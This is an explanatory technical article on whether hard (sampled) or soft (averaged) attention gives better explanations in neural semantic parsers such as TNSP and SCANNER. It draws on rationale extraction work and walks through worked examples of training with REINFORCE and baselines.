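# Hard and soft attention as explanations in neural semantic parsing

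## What is a logical token, and how does soft attention help a model predict it?

Semantic parsing translates a sentence into a logical form, a formal expression that a computer can execute, for example against a database. The answer returned is called the denotation. Question answering, robot control and dialogue systems all use semantic parsers. Around 2016, researchers began to build them as neural networks that read a sentence and output its logical form one symbol, or logical token, at a time.

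Such networks need little hand-written knowledge of the database, but it is hard to tell why they produce a given token. Many of them contain an attention mechanism, which gives every word of the sentence a weight for each prediction. The weights look like an explanation because they seem to show which words mattered. In *Learning an Executable Neural Semantic Parser*, Cheng, Reddy and colleagues (2017) built a transition-based neural semantic parser (TNSP) that allows several kinds of attention to be compared as explanations. Its basic form uses soft attention, which predicts from a weighted average of all the words. Another version samples a single word instead.

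### A question and its logical form

One of the examples in the TNSP paper is the question "which daughter of Barack Obama was named Most Influential Teens in the year 2014". Its logical form is

`and(daughterOf(Barack Obama), InfluentialTeensByYear(2014))`

and its denotation is Malia Obama.

The notation is FunQL (functional query language). According to the University of Texas at Austin's *Geoquery* documentation, Kate and colleagues developed it in 2005 for questions about US geography. *Learning Dependency-Based Compositional Semantics* (Liang, Jordan and Klein, 2011) lists SQL, Prolog and lambda calculus as other languages used for logical forms.

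In FunQL, an entity such as `Barack Obama` denotes the set containing only that entity. A relation such as `daughterOf` denotes the set of all entity pairs that the database links by that relation. Applying a relation $r$ to an entity $e_1$ gives every entity $e$ for which the pair $(e_1, e)$ belongs to $r$, so `daughterOf(Barack Obama)` denotes his two daughters. `InfluentialTeensByYear(2014)` denotes the teenagers on that year's list. The operator `and` intersects these two sets, which leaves Malia.

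The other operators also work on sets. `or` forms the union, and `count` returns the number of members. `argmax` and `argmin` select the members with the highest or lowest value of some relation, so `argmax(daughterOf(Barack Obama), age)` is the eldest daughter. `filter` keeps the members that pass a comparison, such as being older than five.

FunQL has no variables, which makes it less expressive than lambda calculus but also makes every logical form a tree. Operators and relations are the branching points, and the leaves are mostly entities. A network can build such a tree piece by piece in a fixed order.

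The logical form of the example has five logical tokens: `and`, `daughterOf`, `Barack Obama`, `InfluentialTeensByYear` and `2014`. The token `and` is an operator, which is part of FunQL itself and means the same over any database. The other four, two relations and two entities, are specific to the database, and TNSP predicts them in a separate step.

### The gap between wording and database

Relations and entities are the hard logical tokens to predict because people do not word their questions in the vocabulary of a database. Cheng and colleagues give the questions "Where did X graduate from" and "Where did X get his PhD". Both need the relation `education` in Freebase, a large database of general facts, but neither contains the word "education". In the running example, "Barack Obama" matches its entity exactly and "daughter" is close to `daughterOf`, but `InfluentialTeensByYear` corresponds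 to a whole phrase.

Older parsers used a lexicon, a list that pairs expressions with database symbols. People wrote these lists by hand or learned them from data, and either way the coverage was limited. *Learning Structured Natural Language Representations for Semantic Parsing* (Cheng, Reddy and colleagues, 2017) presents SCANNER, an earlier parser that instead first builds a logical form out of words from the sentence itself. For "which states do not border texas" the result is `answer(exclude(states(all), border(texas)))`. SCANNER then replaces words such as "border" with database symbols such as `next_to`.

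TNSP receives no lexicon and has no intermediate stage, so its attention layer has to learn during training which words correspond to which symbols. Cheng and colleagues describe the result as "a context-sensitive probabilistic lexicon".

There is good evidence that attention helps a model predict logical tokens. In *Language to Logical Form with Neural Attention*, Dong and Lapata (2016) trained a parser with and without attention. The parser treats both the sentence and the logical form as plain sequences. Removing attention reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 72.9% on questions about US geography and from 84.2% to 75.7% on queries to a flight booking system. The loss was much smaller on a noisy collection of user-written automation recipes, perhaps because the recipes' descriptions match their programs only loosely.

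Without attention, Dong and Lapata's decoder (the part of the network that writes the output) starts from a single summary of the sentence and never returns to the individual words. These figures therefore show the value of going back to the words at every step, but not whether the weights are highest on the words a person would pick. On that question, Dong and Lapata plot a few examples, in which the heavily weighted words do correspond to the right symbols.

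### How TNSP builds a logical form

TNSP first encodes the sentence with a bidirectional LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory. Learned gates control what enters the memory, what leaves it and what the network passes on. One LSTM reads the sentence left to right and a second reads it right to left. For each word, TNSP joins the two resulting vectors into one, the word vector in context.

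Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), who introduced this form of attention in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, point out that each such vector holds information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on nearby words. The vector for "Influential" can therefore carry information about "Most", "Teens" or even "2014".

The parser then builds the tree on a stack, a list in which items join and leave only at the top. The procedure resembles the top-down generation of syntax trees by Dyer, Kuncoro and colleagues in *Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2016). It has three operations:

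- NT opens a new branching point (a non-terminal) for an operator or a relation.
- TER adds an end point (a terminal), usually an entity.
- RED, for "reduce", closes the most recent open branch and turns it into a single finished item.

The table follows the running example. A slash separates the items on the stack, and the top is on the right.

| Step | Operation | Logical token | Stack afterwards |
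|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NT(and) | `and` | `and(` |
| 2 | NT(relation) | `daughterOf` | `and(` / `daughterOf(` |
| 3 | TER(entity) | `Barack Obama` | `and(` / `daughterOf(` / `Barack Obama` |
| 4 | RED | | `and(` / `daughterOf(Barack Obama)` |
| 5 | NT(relation) | `InfluentialTeensByYear` | `and(` / `daughterOf(Barack Obama)` / `InfluentialTeensByYear(` |
| 6 | TER(entity) | `2014` | `and(` / `daughterOf(Barack Obama)` / `InfluentialTeensByYear(` / `2014` |
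| 7 | RED | | `and(` / `daughterOf(Barack Obama)` / `InfluentialTeensByYear(2014)` |
| 8 | RED | | `and(daughterOf(Barack Obama), InfluentialTeensByYear(2014))` |

In steps 2, 3, 5 and 6, the operation only creates a placeholder ("some relation" or "some entity"), and a second prediction fills it. Step 1 needs no second prediction because NT(and) already specifies its token.

FunQL's grammar restricts which operations the parser can choose at each step. It fixes the number and types of arguments each symbol takes, and once a symbol has all its arguments, the parser must apply RED. All three RED steps in the table are therefore automatic. The restrictions also guarantee a well-formed logical form, whereas a parser that writes logical forms as plain sequences has to learn to match brackets.

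TNSP also has a bottom-up version, which starts with `Barack Obama`, wraps `daughterOf` around it and adds `and` last. It predicts the same tokens in a different order.

The network chooses the next operation or token using a vector that represents the stack. It computes this vector with a stack-LSTM, which Dyer, Ballesteros and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Transition-Based Dependency Parsing with Stack Long Short-Term Memory*. A stack-LSTM is an LSTM with a pointer to the top of the stack. Adding an item extends the sequence from the pointer, and removing one moves the pointer back to the earlier state, which is still in memory. The vector at the pointer summarises everything on the stack. When TNSP closes a branch, it removes the parent symbol and its children from the stack, combines the parent's vector with the average of the children's vectors, and puts the result back as one item.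 After step 4, `daughterOf(Barack Obama)` is a single item on the stack.

In the syntactic parser of Dyer and colleagues, words leave the input list as the parser processes them, so the list contains only what remains to be parsed. A semantic parser cannot remove words this way because its training data don't show which word produced which token. TNSP therefore keeps all the word vectors available throughout, and the network needs another way to emphasize the part of the sentence that matters at each step.

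### The soft attention formulas

Soft attention does this in four stages. Let $b_i$ be the word vector in context of the $i$-th word, and let $s_t$ be the stack vector at step $t$. First, the network computes a score for each word:

$$u_t^i = V \tanh(W_b b_i + W_s s_t)$$

The matrices $W_b$ and $W_s$ and the vector $V$ are learned in training. The function tanh maps every number into the range from −1 to 1. The score $u_t^i$ measures how well word $i$ fits the current state of the stack. Because $s_t$ changes from step to step, the same word can score high at one step and low at the next.

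Second, the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights:

$$\alpha_t^i = \frac{\exp(u_t^i)}{\sum_j \exp(u_t^j)}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all words $j$ of the sentence. The weights add up to one and are always positive, so a word with a low score gets a small weight but never zero. For example, suppose a sentence had only the three words "Influential", "Teens" and "daughter", with invented scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their weights would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

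Third, the network averages the word vectors with these weights:

$$\bar{b}_t = \sum_i \alpha_t^i \, b_i$$

Fourth, it predicts the next logical token $y_{t+1}$ from the average and the stack vector together:

$$p(y_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{oy} \tanh(W_f [\bar{b}_t, s_t])\big)$$

The square brackets join the two vectors end to end. $W_f$ is a learned matrix that mixes them, and $W_{oy}$ is another that produces one score for every candidate relation and entity. The final softmax converts those scores into probabilities. The list of candidates is short for a small database such as the one on US geography, which has 698 entities and 24 relations. The list for Freebase would be enormous, so TNSP can first look for entities that the sentence might mention and then score only those and the relations that link them.

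At step 5 of the example, the stack already holds `daughterOf(Barack Obama)`. A well-trained network should give low scores to "daughter" and "Obama" and higher scores to the words in "Most Influential Teens in the year". The average then lies close to the vectors of that phrase, and `InfluentialTeensByYear` should come out as the most probable relation. The stack vector is used to compute both the scores and the final prediction, so a token never depends on the attended words alone.

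Bahdanau and colleagues interpret the average $\bar{b}_t$ as the expected word vector, where $\alpha_t^i$ is the probability that word $i$ is the source of the next token. They also give a reason to prefer an average to a single word, using an example from English-to-French translation. To translate "the" in "the man", a system has to choose between "le", "la", "les" and "l'" based on the next word. With soft attention, their network could draw on both words, and it correctly produced "l'homme". Because each of the four stages is a smooth function of the one before, ordinary gradient-based training can also adjust all the weights at once.

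### Which predictions use which attention

TNSP chooses its operations in nearly the same manner. The scoring parameters are shared, and the formula for the next operation $a_{t+1}$ differs from the one for tokens only in its output matrix, $W_{oa}$ in place of $W_{oy}$:

$$p(a_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{oa} \tanh(W_f [\bar{b}_t, s_t])\big)$$

The training objective has two matching parts. The log-probability of a logical form $l$ given a sentence $x$ is the log-probability of its operations $a$ plus that of its relations and entities $y$ given those operations:

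$$\log p(l \mid x) = \log p(a \mid x) + \log p(y \mid x, a)$$

When Cheng and colleagues switch to sampling a word, they change only the second part, so every version of TNSP predicts its operations with soft attention. The operators `and`, `or`, `count`, `argmax`, `argmin` and `filter` come with their operations, so they are also predicted with soft attention, and only relations and entities can come from a sampled word.

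This limits what the sampled words can explain. In the running example, they could account for four of the five tokens, but never for `and`. In "How many daughters does Obama have?", a reader would connect "how many" to `count`, but no version of TNSP selects those words as the source of the operator. SCANNER has the same division. Cheng and colleagues considered extracting words for its operators too, since "not" is a clear cue for `exclude`, but did not find this helpful in their experiments. Even when a sampled word determines the relation, as it could at step 5, the model uses the average over the whole sentence to predict that a relation belongs there.

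## Why let the model look at only one word?

Cheng and colleagues added word sampling to TNSP to make the parser easier to interpret. They object that soft attention gives every word in the question some probability of triggering every logical token, which "offers little in the way of interpretability". If the parser instead samples one word and predicts from that word's vector, a reader can at least name the word the parser used for each relation or entity.

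The complaint is a little imprecise. Soft attention gives each word one weight per step, not a separate probability for each candidate token. The weights can also be very uneven. If "Influential" had a weight of 0.98, a reader would lose little by ignoring the other words. Soft attention becomes difficult to interpret when several words have substantial weights, because the prediction then depends on a mixture of them.

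### A mixture compared with a sample

Suppose a sentence has three words with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and their attention weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Soft attention passes on the weighted average:

$$0.5\,(1,0) + 0.3\,(0,1) + 0.2\,(1,1) = (0.7,\ 0.5)$$

None of the three words has this vector. Hard attention treats the same weights as probabilities and passes on one of the original vectors, choosing (1, 0) 50% of the time, (0, 1) 30% and (1, 1) 20%.

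Suppose a predictor outputs a certain token only if both numbers in the vector are above 0.4. With soft attention, it outputs the token every time. A reader who looked for the reason in the word with the highest weight would be misled, since neither (1, 0) nor (0, 1) meets the condition on its own. With hard attention, the predictor outputs the token only when it receives the third word, and the reader can see that it did.

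The same example shows a drawback of sampling. Because the choice is random, two runs on the same question can select different words, and the word with a weight of 0.2 is selected one time in five. A reader still needs the full set of weights to know how likely the other words were. Over many runs, the vectors that hard attention passes on average (0.7, 0.5), but in each run the predictor receives only the selected word's vector.

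### Hard attention in image captioning

The contrast between hard and soft attention comes from image captioning. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) used a convolutional network to turn an image into 196 vectors, one for each cell of a 14-by-14 grid. An LSTM then wrote the caption one word at a time. Before each word, an attention layer gave every cell a weight.

Xu and colleagues point out that these weights allow two interpretations. A weight can be the probability that a cell is the right place to look for the next word, or it can be the share that the cell contributes to a blend. If $a_i$ is the vector of cell $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight, the two mechanisms pass on

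$$\hat{z}_{\text{soft}} = \sum_i \alpha_i\, a_i \qquad\qquad \hat{z}_{\text{hard}} = \sum_i s_i\, a_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 for the sampled cell and 0 for all the others. The soft version follows Bahdanau and colleagues.

Xu and colleagues displayed the attended regions for both hard and soft attention and considered the results close to human intuition. They also used these displays to understand mistakes, such as the caption "A man wearing a hat and a hat on a skateboard". They did not present hard attention as more interpretable than soft attention.

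Hard attention did well on caption quality too. BLEU-4 measures how much a caption overlaps with human captions in sequences of up to four words. Hard attention scored 21.3 on this measure against 19.5 for soft attention on the Flickr8k image collection, and 25.0 against 24.3 on the larger COCO collection. Soft attention scored higher on COCO by a second measure, METEOR, with 23.9 against 23.0. These results gave a developer in 2015 little reason to expect that hard attention would reduce accuracy.

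### Rationales for beer ratings

Cheng and colleagues describe hard attention as a way of "rationalizing neural predictions", which is the title of a paper on text classification by Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016). Lei and colleagues were concerned with fields such as medicine, where people need to check the basis of a prediction before they act on it. They wanted a network to produce a rationale, a short part of the input that is enough for the prediction alone. For example, if a network predicts that a reviewer gave a beer five stars for its look, the rationale might be the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color".

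Their system has two networks. The first, the generator, reads the whole review, computes a probability of selection for each word, and then samples a yes or no for each. The second network receives only the selected words and predicts the rating. Lei and colleagues call it the encoder, although its role is closer to that of the predictor in TNSP. The training data contain ratings but no marked rationales, so the generator has to learn which words are useful from how well the encoder predicts the ratings.

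The generator has two versions. One decides on each word independently, given the review. The other is recurrent, so it also uses its earlier decisions, which helps it select phrases and avoid repetition.

Accurate prediction alone would not produce short rationales. As Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) note in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, the generator could simply select the entire text, and the system would then be an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the prediction error. For a single rating $y$ and a prediction $\tilde{y}$, the cost is

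$$(\tilde{y} - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $z_t$ is 1 if the generator selects word $t$ and 0 otherwise. The first penalty counts the selected words. The second counts the switches between selected and unselected words, so it discourages gaps. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ control how strict the penalties are.

In the beer experiments, Lei and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$. Selecting three adjacent words out of seven, as in 0111000, involves two switches, so the penalty is $3\lambda_1 + 2 \times 2\lambda_1 = 7\lambda_1$. Spreading the three words out, as in 0101010, involves six switches and raises the penalty to $15\lambda_1$. Scattered words therefore have to improve the prediction considerably to be worth selecting.

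### What the beer test showed

The reviews came from BeerAdvocate, where users describe a beer in writing and rate several aspects of it. The ratings tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so a network could predict the rating for appearance from remarks about taste. To reduce this problem, Lei and colleagues trained on subsets of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings were less correlated.

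They tested on about 1,000 reviews in which each sentence was labeled with the aspect or aspects it describes. Precision is the percentage of selected words that lie in sentences about the right aspect. The comparison included a support vector machine (an older type of classifier, here based on single words and word pairs) and a neural network with soft attention. The attention network predicted from a weighted average of the whole review, and its highest-weighted words served as its rationale. All the methods selected a similar share of the words, 13% or 14% for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate.

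| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Soft attention, highest-weighted words | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Generator with independent choices | 94.8% | 93.8% | 79.3% |
| Recurrent generator | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |

The recurrent generator's lead over soft attention is large, especially for appearance and palate, but it does not come from sampling alone. The penalty for gaps favours runs of adjacent words, which usually belong to the same sentence, the unit used to measure precision. The attention network had no such penalty, and its highest-weighted words did not need to be sufficient for the prediction because it always predicted from the full average. The test supports training a network to select its evidence, but it cannot separate the effect of a hard choice from that of the penalties.

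With only a small part of each review, the prediction error was close to that of the best network that read the full text. In long and untidy texts, leaving words out can even help. In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues used rationales to find similar questions on the AskUbuntu forum. They measured mean average precision, which is higher when similar questions appear nearer the top of the results. Rationales containing 11.6% of the words scored 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question and 60.0 for the title.

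Later tests of the same design have not always reached a precision above 90%. Bastings and colleagues rebuilt the system and obtained 94.8% on appearance, close to the original figure. Their own variant, which uses a different kind of random selection, reached 98.1%. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) reports only 69.3% for the original design when it selects about 10% of the words, though differences in the data or the networks may explain the lower figure.

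Some evidence suggests that the comparison also depends on how long the networks have trained. *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* (2023) studies tasks in which the correct label depends on a small, unknown part of the input. Soft attention performed well on interpretability early in training, and hard attention did so later.

Researchers still use the two-network design. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits Lei and colleagues with the first version for text. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, apply it to newer language and image networks. They replace everything outside the rationale with zeros before the second network makes its prediction. Their reason, much the same as in 2016, is that popular tools for explaining a network after training may highlight features that were not important to its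 prediction.

### SCANNER: select a word, then translate it

SCANNER, a two-stage parser, brought this idea to semantic parsing. Cheng and colleagues cite Lei and colleagues for the idea, and present the words SCANNER selects as a possible way to rationalize its predictions.

The first stage, which builds a tree from words in the question, uses the same operations as TNSP. To add a relation or an entity to the tree, SCANNER uses the stack vector to compute a probability for each candidate word. In "which states do not border texas", the candidates for a relation are "which", "states", "do", "not" and "border", and the only candidate for an entity is "texas". Operators come from a fixed list.

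The second stage replaces each selected word with a database symbol and leaves the shape of the tree unchanged:

| Item in the first tree | Where it comes from | Item in the logical form |
|---|---|---|
| `answer` | List of operators | `answer` |
| `exclude` | List of operators | `exclude` |
| `states` | The question | `state` |
| `all` | List of operators | `all` |
| `border` | The question | `next_to` |
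| `texas` | The question | `texas` |

To translate a selected word $w$, SCANNER compares its word vector in context, $b_w$, with a learned vector $v_g$ for each database symbol $g$:

$$p(g \mid w) \propto \exp\big(b_w^{\top}\, W_{ug}\, v_g\big)$$

The learned matrix $W_{ug}$ determines which features of the word should match which features of the symbol. The sign $\propto$ means that SCANNER divides the results by their total, so the probabilities add up to one. Given the vector for "border", a trained model should give `next_to` the highest probability.

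This formula has no other inputs, so it doesn't use the vectors of the other words or the state of the stack. Cheng and colleagues therefore compare the second stage to learning a lexicon. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, this lexicon can translate the same word differently in different questions, because the word's contextual vector changes with the sentence.

One limitation of the design is that the tree of words and the final logical form must have the same shape, so one word cannot become two relations. Cheng and colleagues mention that Freebase has no relation for "daughter" and expresses it with two relations, one for "female" and one for "child". The relation `daughterOf` in the running example is therefore a simplification.

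Second, a single word is often not enough to choose among the many relations in Freebase, whereas in a small database such as the one on US geography, a word tends to correspond to one relation. For Freebase, Cheng and colleagues added a reranker, a separate model that compares complete candidate logical forms using features such as the similarity between a relation and the whole question. So on Freebase questions, the selected words help produce the candidates but do not alone determine the final choice.

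### TNSP: sample a word, then predict

TNSP drops the intermediate tree of words and makes the selection inside its attention layer. It computes the scores $u_t^i$ and the attention weights $\alpha_t^i$ with the same formulas as before. It then draws one position $k$ from the $n$ words of the question, using the weights as probabilities:

$$k \sim (\alpha_t^1, \alpha_t^2, \ldots, \alpha_t^n)$$

The vector of the word at that position takes the place of the average in the prediction formula:

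$$p(y_{t+1}) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_{oy} \tanh(W_f [b_k, s_t])\big)$$

Hard attention differs from soft attention only in using $b_k$ in place of $\bar{b}_t$. This makes training harder because ordinary gradients cannot pass through the random draw that selects $b_k$.

At step 5 of the running example, the parser must predict `InfluentialTeensByYear`. In Cheng and colleagues' illustration of this step, soft attention spreads its weights over the whole question, while hard attention selects only "Influential". With the invented weights used earlier for a three-word sentence (0.67 for "Influential", 0.24 for "Teens" and 0.09 for "daughter"), the parser would select "Influential" about two times in three. It would have to predict the relation from the vector of "daughter" about one time in eleven.

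The stack vector $s_t$ remains in the formula, an important difference from SCANNER. It helps because the right token often depends on what the parser has already built. After `daughterOf(Barack Obama)`, a second `daughterOf` is unlikely. But the stack vector also gives the predictor information besides the sampled word. If most training questions about daughters were also about the same list of teenagers, the parser might predict `InfluentialTeensByYear` from the stack alone, whichever word it had sampled.

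### What each predictor receives

The systems for text differ in how strictly they limit the information available for a prediction:

| System | Input to the prediction |
|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | The selected words only, which a separate network reads without the rest of the text |
| SCANNER, second stage | The word vector in context of one selected word |
| TNSP with hard attention | The word vector in context of one sampled word, and the stack vector |
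| TNSP with soft attention | The average of all the word vectors in context, and the stack vector |

The design of Lei and colleagues is the strictest, even though it can select many words. Its second network reads only the selected words, so an unselected word can affect the rating only by influencing the selection. In SCANNER and TNSP, the selected word's contextual vector already carries information about the rest of the question. Limiting these parsers to one position in the sentence therefore doesn't limit them to one word's information, and the selected word may not be a faithful explanation of the prediction.

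Choosing exactly one word simplifies the training objective. A one-word selection cannot be too long or split into separate pieces, so TNSP does not need the two penalties that Lei and colleagues had to adjust.

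## How can a model be trained through a random choice?

Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would affect the error. After each training example, backpropagation computes the gradients, and the training program uses them to adjust the parameters and reduce the error. Soft attention suits this method because slightly different scores give a slightly different average. With hard attention, slightly different scores usually lead to the same word, so the error doesn't change and the gradient provides no basis for adjusting the scores.

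### Where backpropagation stops

To sample a word, a program can divide the range from 0 to 1 among the words in proportion to their weights, then draw a random number in that range. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a number below 0.5 selects the first word, a number from 0.5 to 0.8 selects the second, and anything higher selects the third.

Suppose the number is 0.6. If training raises the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51, the program still selects the second word and makes the same prediction, so the derivative is zero. When the first weight passes 0.6, the selection jumps to the first word, and there is no usable derivative at the jump. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) describes the same difficulty for neurons that can only be on or off.

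Repeating the draw many times does not help. Gourevitch, Durmus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Categorical Reparameterization with Denoising Diffusion models* that the average of these derivatives is zero even though the gradient of the average error is not. The average error depends on the weights because a higher weight for a useful word makes the parser select it more often. A training method has to measure this effect in some other way.

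The selected vector $b_k$ is an ordinary input to the predictor, so backpropagation can train the predictor and the LSTMs that produced the vector. But it cannot reach the scoring parameters $V$, $W_b$ and $W_s$ through the random draw. TNSP also uses these parameters to choose its operations, which gives them some training, but not in selecting words for relations or entities.

### A lower bound on the marginal likelihood

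Because the training data do not mark which word belongs to which token, the model has to consider every word as a possible source. For a single step, let $\alpha_i$ be the attention weight of word $i$, and let $f_i$ be the probability that the predictor gives to the correct token when it receives that word's vector. The marginal likelihood is the total probability of the correct token:

$$p(y) = \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$$

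The natural goal would be to maximise the logarithm of this sum, which a program could compute exactly for a short question. Cheng and colleagues instead maximise the average of the logarithms:

$$L = \sum_i \alpha_i \log f_i \;\le\; \log \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$$

The inequality is a case of Jensen's inequality. The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of several logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of their average. $L$ is therefore a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood. The two are equal if every word with a positive weight gives the correct token the same probability, which includes the case where one word has all the weight.

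One sampled word is enough to estimate $L$. If the parser draws word $k$ and records $\log f_k$, the average over many draws is exactly $L$, which is lower than the log marginal likelihood. Xu and colleagues used the same bound for image captions. The TNSP paper sums over the selections for all the tokens of a logical form at once, but the same argument applies.

Suppose three words have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and give the correct token probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The marginal likelihood is

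$$0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.33$$

and its natural logarithm is −1.11. The bound is

$$0.5 \log 0.1 + 0.3 \log 0.8 + 0.2 \log 0.2 = -1.54$$

The gap comes mostly from the first word. It has a high weight, and the logarithm of 0.1 is a large negative number.

*Learning Wake-Sleep Recurrent Attention Models* (Ba, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2015) describes two odd effects of this bound early in training. One is that it exaggerates differences between bad choices. Raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02 increases the logarithm as much as raising it from 0.4 to 0.8, although the model probably looked in the wrong place at both 0.01 and 0.02.

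The other is that the predictor learns from bad selections as much as from good ones. If TNSP samples "daughter" when the correct token is `InfluentialTeensByYear`, training pushes the predictor to produce that relation from the vector of "daughter". This could weaken the link a reader wants to see between the selected word and the token.

Ba and colleagues reduce both effects by drawing several samples and taking the logarithm of their average probability. In the example, two samples raise the bound from −1.54 to −1.36. More samples bring it closer to −1.11, but each one requires another prediction.

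### The REINFORCE gradient

To maximise $L$, the training program needs its derivative with respect to a parameter $\theta$. Both $\alpha_i$ and $f_i$ can depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms for each word:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \left[ \alpha_i \frac{\partial \log f_i}{\partial \theta} + \log f_i \, \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

This is not yet an average over draws, because the second term is not multiplied by $\alpha_i$. The derivative of a logarithm supplies the missing factor. Since $\partial \log \alpha_i / \partial \theta$ equals $(\partial \alpha_i / \partial \theta) / \alpha_i$, the program can replace $\partial \alpha_i / \partial \theta$ with $\alpha_i \, \partial \log \alpha_i / \partial \theta$:

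$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \sum_i \alpha_i \left[ \frac{\partial \log f_i}{\partial \theta} + \log f_i \, \frac{\partial \log \alpha_i}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

The sum is now the average of the bracket when the parser draws words according to their weights. The program can estimate it by drawing $K$ words, $k_1$ to $k_K$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_{m=1}^{K} \left[ \frac{\partial \log f_{k_m}}{\partial \theta} + \log f_{k_m} \, \frac{\partial \log \alpha_{k_m}}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

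The published TNSP equation sums over $K$ samples and divides by $N$, but the two letters must stand for the same number. Cheng and colleagues use one sample for each training case, so $K = 1$.

The term with $\log f$ inside the derivative uses ordinary backpropagation to train the predictor to give the correct token a higher probability when it receives the selected word. The term with $\log \alpha$ inside the derivative trains the attention layer by trial and error. It changes the probability of selecting that word again in proportion to how good the prediction was.

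This trial-and-error estimate is REINFORCE, a method that Williams published in 1992 for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning terms, the attention layer is the policy, the choice of a word is an action, and $\log f_k$ is the reward. The method needs only the value of the reward, so it works even though no derivative passes through the random choice.

### Why the best word can lose

The REINFORCE estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from a single draw can point in the wrong direction. For softmax weights, the derivative of $\log \alpha_k$ is $1 - \alpha_k$ with respect to the score of the selected word $k$ and $-\alpha_j$ with respect to the score of any other word $j$. Multiplying each derivative by the reward gives the direction in which training changes that score.

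In the example, the second word is clearly the best, with a probability of 0.8 for the correct token. Its reward is $\log 0.8 = -0.22$. If the parser samples it, the change to its own score is

$$-0.22 \times (1 - 0.3) = -0.16$$

so training lowers the score of the best word. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so every word loses score when the parser selects it, unless its prediction was perfect. Good words lose less than bad ones. The second word rises in the long run because it gains when the parser samples either of the others.

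A baseline corrects this. The program subtracts a reference value $b$ from the reward, so the attention term becomes

$$(\log f_k - b)\,\frac{\partial \log \alpha_k}{\partial \theta}$$

With $b = -1.5$, the second word's adjusted reward is about +1.28, and sampling it raises its score by 0.89. The table shows the changes to the first, second and third words' scores, in that order, for each of the three possible draws.

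| Sampled word | Chance | Reward | Changes without baseline | Changes with baseline −1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | −2.30 | −1.15, +0.69, +0.46 | −0.40, +0.24, +0.16 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.22 | +0.11, −0.16, +0.04 | −0.64, +0.89, −0.26 |
| Third | 0.2 | −1.61 | +0.80, +0.48, −1.29 | +0.05, +0.03, −0.09 |
| Average | | | −0.38, +0.40, −0.01 | −0.38, +0.40, −0.01 |

The averages are the same in both columns, but the individual draws lie much closer to them with the baseline. The variance, summed over the three scores, falls from about 1.23 to 0.20. Without the baseline, the program would have to average about six independent samples to get a variance as low as one sample gives with it.

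### Why a baseline adds no bias

The average change stays the same for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled word. The baseline contributes $-b \, \partial \log \alpha_k / \partial \theta$ to each estimate. Apart from the minus sign, its average over all draws is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i \, b \, \frac{\partial \log \alpha_i}{\partial \theta} = b \sum_i \frac{\partial \alpha_i}{\partial \theta} = b \, \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \sum_i \alpha_i = b \, \frac{\partial 1}{\partial \theta} = 0$$

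The weights always add up to one, so changing the parameters cannot alter their total. The proof takes $b$ out of the sum, which is possible only if $b$ is the same for every word the parser could have drawn. A baseline may therefore depend on the question, the stack or the correct token, but one that depended on the sampled word could bias the estimate. For example, if $b$ were the reward itself, every adjusted reward would be zero and the attention layer would get no training from the draw.

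Bengio and colleagues also derived the constant baseline that gives the lowest variance for on/off neurons. It is an average of the losses that gives more weight to outcomes that move the parameter more. The same calculation for the three scores in the example gives a baseline of −1.30 and a variance of 0.18. The rougher value of −1.5 gives a variance almost as low.

### Soft attention as the baseline in TNSP

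Cheng and colleagues use the soft attention predictor as the baseline, so $b$ is the log-probability that soft attention gives the correct token. A baseline of −1.5, for instance, means a probability of 0.22. Training makes the sampled word more likely if it leads to a better prediction than soft attention does, and less likely if it leads to a worse one.

This choice satisfies the condition in the proof, because the average is the same whichever word the parser samples. Deng, Kim and colleagues (2018) explain in *Latent Alignment and Variational Attention* why it also tends to reduce the variance. The intuitive baseline is the average reward over all words, −1.54 in the example, but computing it requires a prediction from every word. Soft attention approximates this baseline with less computation, by averaging the vectors and making one prediction from the result.

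The approximation is close when one word has nearly all the weight, or when the predictor responds almost linearly to its input. It is poor in the earlier example of a predictor that needs both numbers of a vector to be above 0.4, because the average meets the condition but two of the three words do not. Soft attention would predict the token with near certainty, and $b$ would be close to zero. The estimate would remain correct on average, but the baseline would hardly reduce its variance.

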